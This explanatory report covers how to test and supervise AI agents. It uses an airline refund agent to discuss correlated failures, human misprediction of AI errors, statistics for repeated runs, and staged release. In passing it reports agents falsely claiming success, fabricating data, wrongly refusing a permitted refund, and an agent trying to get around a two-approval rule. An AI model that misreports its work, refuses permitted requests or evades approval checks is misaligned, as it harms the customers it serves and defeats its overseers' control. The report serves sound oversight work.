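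*Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026) reports that all five models it tested invented the same 127 package names. In April, 53 of those names were still free for anyone to register. The models came from four companies, so shared weights can't explain the overlap. Package names tend to follow conventions, and models that learned the same conventions from much the same public code may invent the same name. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of all five models. A programmer who asks a second model whether the package exists may well be told that it does.

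### Refused by every copy

Suppose a copy of the airline's agent wrongly refuses a passenger's refund, and she starts a new conversation with another copy. With agent B, she would succeed on the second attempt four times out of five, and her chance of three refusals in a row would be under 1%. With agent A, every copy would refuse her, however many times she asked. If the airline sent her appeal to another copy with the same instructions, she would get another refusal instead of an independent review.

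Switching to another company may not help her either. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani (2022) uses the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision maker. The paper tests whether sharing components, such as training data or a model, increases it. Sharing training data reliably did. Results were mixed when decision makers shared a foundation model, a large general model that each adapts to its own needs, because the method of adaptation strongly affected homogenization. Two airlines that use the same model with different instructions may therefore refuse different passengers.

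Kim and colleagues simulated the problem in hiring, with 20 models, 60 real résumés and 30 job descriptions. In one set of simulations, every firm ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none. Some of the excluded applicants were no doubt unsuited to the job, so these percentages don't measure wrongful rejections.

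Sending more applications also helped less when all the firms used the same model. Someone who sent 30 applications was then about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

The simulations also show a benefit of sharing a model. When each firm has one place and fills it, firms that share a model hire as many people as firms that don't, and the people hired get jobs they ranked higher. This happens because applicants who score highly get several offers and can choose among them. Applicants whom the model scores too low are worse off, because the other firms use the same model and reject them too.

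Sharing an algorithm can hurt employers too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms may make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own method. If one firm misjudges an applicant, another with its own method may still hire them, but a shared algorithm repeats the mistake at every firm. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, the best-rated applicants were least likely to be hired when every firm that used a model used the same one. Firms did best when each used one of five recent models, all from different companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

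### Separate people, shared mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program. If three versions run side by side and the majority decides, the other two can outvote a faulty one. Suppose each version fails on 1% of inputs. If the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on about 0.03% of inputs. If all three fail on the same inputs, the majority still fails on 1% of inputs.

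In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from the same specification. Each version was very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the test inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures were independent.

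*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to their causes. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, because parts of the problem were harder than others. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The programmers worked separately, but they had similar training and were solving the same problem, so their programs still failed together.

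The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes how cheap code from language models has revived interest in the method. A company can now order dozens of versions of a program for less than one used to cost. But if copies of one model write them all, the copies have far more in common than the students did.

People's errors are also correlated outside programming. Two Dutch speakers had an error consistency of 0.33 on Van Noord and Voors's word puzzles. Error consistency equals ρ when two decision makers are equally accurate, so the speakers' ρ was about 0.33, compared with roughly 0.6 for two copies of GPT-5.5 on airline tasks. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but both figures are well above zero.

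People who follow a common instruction can behave much more like copies. From the 1950s, doctors and popular childcare books in several Western countries advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. By about 1970 there was good evidence against the advice, but it didn't change widely until around 1990. Thousands of careful professionals repeated the same mistake for decades, so errors on this scale aren't unique to AI.

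That mistake was printed in books, where a sceptical researcher could check it against the evidence. Similarly, an airline can read its refund policy and find the bad rule that all its clerks are following. But copies of an agent also share habits that nobody wrote down, such as naming the same nonexistent package, and reading the agent's instructions won't reveal them.

Clerks also differ in ways that help expose a shared error. Among a hundred clerks who took the same faulty training course, a few will have missed that session, worked at another airline or decided that the rule made no sense. They will refund a voucher that their colleagues refuse. Eventually two passengers will find out they were treated differently, or a manager will ask why the same voucher gets two different answers. If every copy of an agent refuses the voucher, there is no inconsistency to notice, and the refusals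 look like a consistently applied policy.

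## How well do people predict where an agent will fail?

An airline has to decide which requests its AI agent may handle without supervision. Managers can't test every kind of request, so they look at some of the agent's work and guess how it will do on the rest, as they do with new clerks. Researchers have been testing how accurate these guesses are for AI since at least 2023, mostly with models that answer single questions.

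### Judging a model by one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 guesses from people recruited online about whether an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. Each participant estimated the chance of a correct answer, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tests on subjects such as law, arithmetic and moral reasoning.

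For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. A small language model trained on the data could predict from the text of the two questions whether people would revise their estimates, with a discrimination of 0.81. It predicted that people would do so more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

Vafa and colleagues then used this predictor in place of people to score eight models. A model scores well if people who have seen one of its answers would expect it to succeed on the questions it gets right and fail on those it gets wrong. For each question, the score is:

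*b* if the model is right, or *α*(1 − *b*) if it is wrong

Here *b* is the predicted belief that the model will succeed, and *α* is the weight given to errors. An *α* of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, while an *α* of 99 suits someone who must be 99% sure it will be right. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached.

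| Model | Must be 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a capable model can give people false confidence, so that they use it for questions it gets wrong. In one of their examples, people who saw Llama-2 correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could solve an arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong.

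The reversal is small, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392 at the highest threshold. The order may be partly chance, since only 500 pairs of questions were sampled. Dividing by the highest possible total also removes GPT-4's main advantage, which is that it makes fewer errors. The stronger finding is that people were hardly better at knowing when to doubt GPT-4 than when to doubt a far weaker model.

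### From hard tasks to easy ones

Human abilities are correlated, so a person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easier one of the same kind. Someone who trusts a model with arithmetic because it can do economics is assuming that this also holds for the model. The inference is less reliable when abilities are less correlated.

Suppose that half of a group of workers can do a hard task and 80% can do an easy one. If the two abilities were unrelated, 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the workers could do both. A correlation of *r* between them adds 0.2*r* to that share, which gives:

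chance of passing the easy task after passing the hard one = (0.4 + 0.2*r*) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 + 0.4*r*

chance of passing the hard task after failing the easy one = (0.1 − 0.2*r*) ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 − *r*

| Correlation | Passes the easy task, having passed the hard one | Passes the hard task, having failed the easy one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 40% |
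| 0 | 80% | 50% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the highest possible in this example, a manager who has seen a worker do the hard task doesn't need to check the easy one. At zero, success on the hard task doesn't help predict success on the easy one, and a fifth of the workers who passed the hard task will fail the easy one. The last column shows the opposite mistake, which is to dismiss workers who fail the easy task but could do the hard one. If the manager dismisses everyone who fails the easy task, none of them could have done the hard task at a correlation of 0.5, but half of them could have at zero.

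The inference can also be right for the wrong reason. If 99% of agents can do an easy task, a manager who assumes that a particular agent can do it will nearly always be right, whatever the correlation between tasks. This is roughly true of exam questions, since recent models seldom fail the ones students find easy. The assumption is riskier for tasks that look easy but that agents often fail, such as finding the word "data" in a set of letters.

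People seem to expect abilities in different topics to go together even more strongly in AI than in each other. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a human or AI partner. The researchers had chosen human and AI partners with similar accuracy in each topic. Participants still expected the AI's abilities in the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, so habits carried over from judging people don't fully explain over-trust in AI.

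### Human difficulty as a guide

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people predict what AI will find difficult from what humans find difficult, a tendency they call human projection. They tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school exam. The 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, and whether it solved a problem was unrelated to how many adults had got that problem wrong.

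The researchers asked 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, and 222 others to estimate a randomly chosen person's chance. All participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. The figures below are approximate.

| | Easiest problems for people | Hardest problems for people |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success of a person | 85% | 30% |
| Estimated success of ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
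| Actual success of ChatGPT | 80% | 80% |

Participants overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell only about half as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for a person. People who were especially optimistic about the human test-taker produced almost the same slope, so participants may have treated ChatGPT as a person who was very good at maths. The shallower slope doesn't necessarily mean that they relied less on human difficulty when judging AI.

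Participants then saw ChatGPT pass or fail one more problem and revised an earlier estimate. As the theory predicts, their estimates rose more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one, and fell more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux's results imply that solving one of the hardest problems raised estimates about 13 percentage points more than solving one of the easiest, while failing an easy problem lowered them only about 5 points more than failing a hard one.

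This version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and its flat success rate isn't typical of models. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated easier. The experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. Human difficulty can therefore help predict where a model will fail, but people go wrong when they rely on it more than its relation to model accuracy justifies.

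### Giving up after an absurd answer

Comparing AI with people can also lead users to trust it too little. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot that matches each question to one of a set of human-checked answers. When the matching fails, the user gets a good answer to a different question.

The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the same for everyone, and the last two were useless. Half of the participants saw useless answers that a reasonable person might give after misunderstanding the question, and the other half saw stranger ones. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a reasonable misunderstanding, while a discussion of baby food brands is a strange one. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer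 as equally useless.

The strange answers reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and reduced their trust by 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of people who had seen strange answers chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. Those are only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is better evidence. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the gap can't reflect a difference in its quality.

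*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people avoided an algorithmic forecaster after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more general "anthropocentric bias", in which people dismiss an ability because a model doesn't show it in a recognisably human way. It also warns against the opposite error of reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily.

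Giving up on an accurate system after a strange mistake is sometimes sensible, because the mistake suggests that users may not be able to foresee the next one and may have to check everything. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about systems that are very good on average but whose users can't tell where they are reliable. If checking a refund takes a clerk as long as issuing it, an agent that is right 95% of the time may save no work.

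Strange mistakes are often the easiest to catch. A parent who asks about car seats will notice at once if the answer is about baby food, but might not notice if it recommends the wrong seat. Someone who loses trust in an agent only after absurd mistakes will be too forgiving of plausible ones.

### The effect of a good explanation

People can also use a model's explanation to judge each answer as it comes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with 301 participants and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible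 answers.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a discrimination of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right. Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers included many that the models were unsure of, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%, and anyone who expected ordinary performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

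In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one had 34, and a bare answer with a statement of confidence had 9. Participants were more confident in longer explanations but no better at spotting wrong answers (discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers). The model judges in Advani's study similarly favored confident wording.

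The wording of the explanations can also help people judge whether an answer is right. Participants were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

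This remedy is harder to apply to an agent. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter with a probability, but no single probability in a long run shows whether the agent has done the job. The harness could prompt the agent to state its confidence, but *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models overestimate their ability to complete tasks and remain overconfident as they work through multi-step tasks. A message that faithfully expressed this confidence would pass the overconfidence on to the supervisor.

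### Does experience correct these errors?

Experience improves people's predictions, but slowly and only in part. In the trivia experiment, most participants learned their partner's real score after each set. Their estimates improved over the first four to six sets and then changed little. After all 16 sets, people with an accurate partner still rated an AI about 0.6 questions out of 12 higher than an equally good person. They also hadn't worked out which topics their partner was best and worst at.

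Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured the speed of learning more directly. They gave 240 people a simulated AI assistant for three tasks and scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. For each task, participants decided ten times whether to use the assistant's answer or their own, and saw the correct answer every time.

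Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues changed their estimates of the assistant's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under probability theory. For example, if someone expects an assistant to be right 80% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten past observations, one wrong answer should lower their estimate to about 73%. At the rate measured in the study, it would fall only to about 76%.

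People's estimates also carried over between tasks. For every 10 points more confident they were at the end of one task, they started the next about 3 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because an assistant that is good at grammar may well be better than average at planning. How much carry-over makes sense depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated, which a new user has no way of knowing.

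Dreyfuss and Raux gave people longer to learn. Over 60 maths problems, 117 participants chose between a person and an AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants found this policy and 34% gave the AI every problem. When it was presented as a "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% gave it every problem. In an earlier sample of 309 people, who got less information about the problems' difficulty, presenting the AI as a black box again reduced the share who gave it every problem but didn't increase the share who found the best policy.

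Over-trust did less harm than under-trust in this experiment. On a set of ten easy and ten hard problems, the best policy would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, the AI alone 13.2, and people alone 10.1. Under-trust is also harder to unlearn. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that someone who never uses an AI gets no evidence about it, so even a very pessimistic belief can last indefinitely. Someone who relies on an AI too much will run into its failures, though an agent that reports false successes can hide them.

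There is less evidence from people using real agents. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had 20 students complete five everyday tasks with the agent OpenClaw. The students decided how much to trust it task by task, giving it wide freedom when the stakes were low and demanding confirmation before irreversible actions. This is some evidence that people don't have a single overall level of trust in an agent. But the students were responding to how much harm a failure could do, which is easier to judge than how likely the agent is to fail. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users stayed charitable towards agents even when tasks failed, perhaps because the technology was new to them.

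Neither study scored people's predictions against what the agent then did. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve researchers forecast an agent's performance before it attempted two research projects, and seven put its chance of meeting the highest standard at 30% or less. Two projects are far too few to show whether such forecasts are accurate. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks people how likely they are to delegate similar tasks again after various failures, which measures their willingness to use agents, not the accuracy of their expectations.

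None of these studies followed supervisors through months of work with the same agent. Participants in the experiments on learning also saw the correct result after every answer, whereas an airline may not find out for weeks that a refund was wrong. A manager who has spent six months learning where an agent fails may have to relearn some of it when the developer releases new weights.

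## How should an agent's reliability be tested?

People are bad at predicting an agent's failures even after seeing some of its work, so a company needs tests that don't depend on intuition. Managers have several ways of judging a clerk, but each relies on something that is usually true of people, and most need changing for agents.

| Familiar practice | Assumption behind it | Does it hold for agents? | Replacement |
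|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a report | The worker knows what she did | Often, but false reports look like true ones | Check the resulting state and the log |
| Set a trial task | One success shows that she can do it again | Only where *p* is close to 1 | Repeat each task, and use many tasks |
| Trust a good record | The same worker will be doing similar work | Until the model, instructions or harness change | Retest after each change |
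| Supervise hard cases | Errors fall mostly on cases people find hard | Loosely | Sample easy cases too |
| Correct her after an incident | She will remember | Only if somebody saves the correction | Turn the incident into a permanent test |
| Hire more people as good as she is | Their errors are largely independent | No, copies share errors | Release in stages |

### Records instead of reports

An agent can report a refund that doesn't exist, so a test has to look for the refund itself. *Agentic AI Reliability* (Vudathala, 2026), a guide for programmers, recommends checking the authoritative state, which is the official record. For the airline, that record is in the payment system.

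An agent can reach the right final state even though it broke a rule on the way, for instance by refunding a passenger without checking her identity. To find this, a tester needs the log, which records what the model received, what it wrote and which tool calls the harness executed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from τ-bench's airline tasks. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate the agents' chance of passing five runs in a row by nearly 50%. The logs also revealed failures that didn't show in the scores but would probably be disastrous in real use. Checking only outcomes can therefore make an agent look worse or better than it is.

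Logs are long, so a model may be used to read them, but confident wording can mislead it, as it misled Advani's judges. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends comparing the model's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. For rare disasters, such as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues advise a search that misses as few cases as possible, even if it raises false alarms, since a person can easily dismiss those.

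### How many runs are enough?

An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass it five times in a row 59% of the time, so a few clean runs are weak evidence. A simple formula gives the strength of a clean result. If an agent fails a share *f* of its trials, and the trials are independent, then:

chance of no failures in *n* trials = (1 − *f*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%. With any higher failure rate, a clean result would happen less than one time in 20. Solving the equation gives:

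upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

An airline that sees no failures in 300 independent trials can put the agent's failure rate below about 1%. But 30 tasks run ten times each don't make 300 independent trials, because an agent that passes a task once is likely to pass it again. The correlation between two runs of the same task, ρ, reduces the number of trials that count:

effective number of trials = *T* × *K* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1) × ρ)

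Here *T* is the number of tasks and *K* is the number of runs of each task. With a ρ of 0.6, the rough estimate for GPT-5.5 on airline tasks, the 300 runs are equivalent to 300 ÷ 6.4, or about 47, independent runs. The upper bound is then about 6% rather than 1%.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective trials | Upper bound if no run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 10% |
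| 30 | 10 | 300 | 47 | 6% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 136 | 2% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1% |

Repeating the same 30 tasks soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50, no matter how many times the airline runs them.

These bounds are approximate because the formula for effective trials describes the precision of an average, and a bound based on zero failures behaves a little differently. If *p* varies between tasks according to a beta distribution, a common model for such rates, an exact calculation gives about 4% instead of 6%. ρ is also uncertain and can't be estimated from a test without failures. Most importantly, the bound applies only if the tasks are a random sample of the agent's real work, rather than, for example, thirty requests that an engineer made up.

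New tasks are worth more than repeats, but the airline needs some repeats to tell agent A, which always fails the same tasks, from agent B, which could fail any of them. A reasonable plan is to run many tasks two or three times each, then add runs where the results were mixed or a failure would be expensive. NIST, the US standards institute, offers a more rigorous method in its 2026 report AI 800-3. The method fits one statistical model to all the results to estimate how hard each task is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

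Identical repeats also leave out the variation that passengers will introduce. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton researchers gave agents five rewordings of each task, changed the data format, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well with the tool failures and new formats, but less well with the rewordings. Such a test should include failures without an error message, since agents in the study by Kaynar and colleagues fabricated most often when they received half a table.

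### Easy cases and old records

Close supervision of hard cases makes sense for agents too, but supervising only those cases can miss most of the failures. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 requests look easy and the agent fails 2% of them, while it fails 15% of the 100 that look hard. It then fails 18 easy requests and 15 hard ones, so a supervisor who reviews only the requests that look hard will miss more than half of the failures. The airline should check a random sample of each type of request, then move its supervision to where it finds the failures.

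In one respect, a good record is better evidence about an agent than about a clerk, because the agent's *p* for a given task stays the same as long as nothing changes. But the record applies only to one combination of weights, instructions and harness. If the developer releases new weights and the airline adopts them, its record of 50,000 successful refunds belongs to the old agent. A record in one kind of work is also weak evidence about another. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which presents the Princeton results, notes that an agent's scores can differ substantially between benchmarks.

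The airline can still draw realistic tests from the old record. It can take past requests whose right answers it has since confirmed and run the new agent on them in a copy of its database.

### Incidents as tests

When an agent wrongly refuses a voucher, correcting it may help only the passenger in that conversation. The airline can make the correction last by saving the incident as a regression test, which is what software engineers call a test that checks whether an old fault has come back. For an agent, this takes several steps:

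1. Save the passenger's messages, the relevant database entries and the context, and write down what the agent should have done.
2. Run the unrepaired agent on the saved case repeatedly, to confirm that it fails and estimate how often.
3. Make the repair, then rerun the case along with variations in wording, dates and amounts.
4. Run all of the saved cases again after every change of model, instructions or harness.

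The second step determines how many clean runs the third step needs. If the old agent failed half the time, it would pass five runs in a row by luck only 3% of the time, so five clean runs are good evidence of a repair. If it failed 10% of the time, the airline needs 29 clean runs to bring the chance of a lucky result below 5%.

Testing after changes to the harness matters because a fault may occur only with a particular combination of model and harness, as the invented tool results in Claude Code apparently did. The airline should also rerun its tests on a schedule, because some changes happen without its knowledge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider's settings or software bugs can degrade a model, and that average scores may not reveal the decline.

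A growing collection of past incidents used as tests can make an agent seem more reliable than it is, because engineers may adjust the instructions until every saved case passes while similar requests still fail. To address the same problem in capability tests, the Network's guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust the set-up and keeping the rest unseen for the final measurement.

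### Releasing in stages

A new version of an agent that misunderstands a rule can affect every passenger on its first day, while a new clerk with the same misunderstanding affects only the passengers she serves. Staged release limits the damage by giving the new version a small share of the work at first and a larger share later.

Suppose the airline receives 10,000 requests a day, and every copy of the new version mishandles a type of request that makes up one in 1,000. If the airline releases it to everyone, the agent will fail ten passengers a day. If complaints take a month to reach the right engineer, about 300 passengers will have received a wrong answer by then.

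The 3 ÷ *n* formula also shows how long a stage should last. To have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects one request in 1,000, the new version must handle about 3,000 requests. This takes 30 days at 1% of the airline's traffic and three days at 10%. In either case, the fault will have affected about three passengers by then. A stage should therefore last for a set number of requests, since a week without a fault at 1% of traffic covers only 700.

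To notice a fault when it occurs, somebody has to compare the outcomes with what the airline's policy required. Staged release helps because the old version is still serving the other passengers. If the new version refuses a type of voucher that the old one refunds, the airline can see the difference. A fault will stay hidden if both versions share it or if it appears only in circumstances the stage didn't include, such as a strike.

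### What researchers and standards bodies propose

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends that benchmarks repeat tasks under varied conditions and that developers design agents for reliability as well as capability. It also recommends that companies set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to live use. These requirements should be stricter when an agent acts alone than when a person approves its work. A coding assistant that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to a programmer who reads its suggestions, but the same rate could be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds unsupervised.

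The researchers took these ideas to the US government in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). They asked for standard tests with repeated runs, regular retesting because developers update models often, and an incident-reporting system like the one in aviation, where staff can report mistakes anonymously. Such a system would first need a suitable definition of an incident. According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told the government that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

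The submission also estimates that agents acting alone in critical infrastructure will need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and says no current agent comes close. Demonstrating 99.9% would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and 99.999% would take about 300,000. Swain and Guttmann's general estimate for a trained operator on a single step is 99.7%, which is also below that range. Plants reach higher levels by adding checks and backups around people, and an airline could do the same for an agent.

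Official guidance on repeated runs is less strict than some researchers want. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for organisations that test models and agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and for reports to include the variation on each task and the worst outcomes as well as the average.

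Under the international network's guidance, published in July, testers should run each item more than once, record the number of runs, and balance that number against their budget. The guidance sets no minimum and leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents, including the Princeton study. In August, ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported that NIST had drafted a four-stage method for organisations designing their own tests. That approach suits agents because no public benchmark includes the airline's requests and rules.

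### When testing pays for itself

Repeated testing costs money, but often much less than the failures it prevents. Suppose the airline's agent handles 100,000 requests a month, and every copy fails on the 1% that involve a particular voucher. If each failure costs 20 euros to fix, the fault costs 20,000 euros a month. A test of 300 runs, at 1 euro per run plus 5 euros for a person to check each result, costs 1,800 euros.

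If the airline spends that money on testing 300 different requests picked at random, it has a 95% chance of including at least one of the vouchers. If it instead picks 30 requests and runs each ten times, the chance is only 26%.

For an employee who uses an agent to draft 20 letters a month and reads each one before sending it, 300 test runs would cost more than they could save, because her reading already tests the agent's work. This holds only if she checks the work itself. A manager who approves refunds by reading the agent's summaries, for example, isn't checking the refunds.

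Testers can also reduce the cost. The Network suggests first running a small trial, which may reveal a faulty set-up or an agent that clearly isn't ready. Kirgis and colleagues argue that studying the logs of completed runs costs far less than adding more runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes one such study, which checked whether a cybersecurity test had worked as intended.

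### Will better models make testing unnecessary?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that reliability still needs separate tests because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. It accepts that enough progress in capability would eventually make these tests redundant, since an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent. But in its measurements, which cover 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA's open-ended ones. The more recent models broke the airline's rules much less often, however.

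The researchers designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, so an agent's success rate could rise from 50% to 80% without changing its consistency score. That agent would fail far less often, and a customer would reasonably call it more reliable. The study shows that consistency and the ability to recognise likely failures have improved less than accuracy, but agents could still be failing less often than they used to. The newest models it tested date from mid-2026, and later ones may score better.

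Better agents also need larger tests. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will almost certainly fail at least one of 30 different tasks. One that succeeds 99% of the time has a 74% chance of passing all 30, so the same test will usually miss its faults. An airline may also give the better agent more work and less supervision, which makes each remaining fault more harmful. As agents improve, it can become unnecessary to retest particular tasks that they have passed thousands of times, until something changes.

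### Safeguards that carry over unchanged

Some ways of managing people don't depend on how they make mistakes. A limit on refunds reduces the damage whether a clerk is careless, an agent misreads a table or a passenger deceives either of them. So does making actions reversible, for example by holding a payment for a day before it leaves the account. Princeton University considers reversibility especially important when nobody reviews an agent's work before it takes effect. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among those who responded to the government that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

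The payment system should enforce limits on an agent's permissions, since the agent may not follow a limit that exists only in its instructions. When one of Anthropic's agents tried to get around a rule requiring two approvals, a permission check stopped it.

The size of the limits needs to change. A clerk who may refund up to 500 euros at a time and handles 60 requests a day can pay out at most 30,000 euros before anyone reviews her work. A thousand copies of an agent working at the same rate under the same limit could pay out 30 million euros. So the airline also needs a daily limit for all the copies together and a way to stop them all at once.
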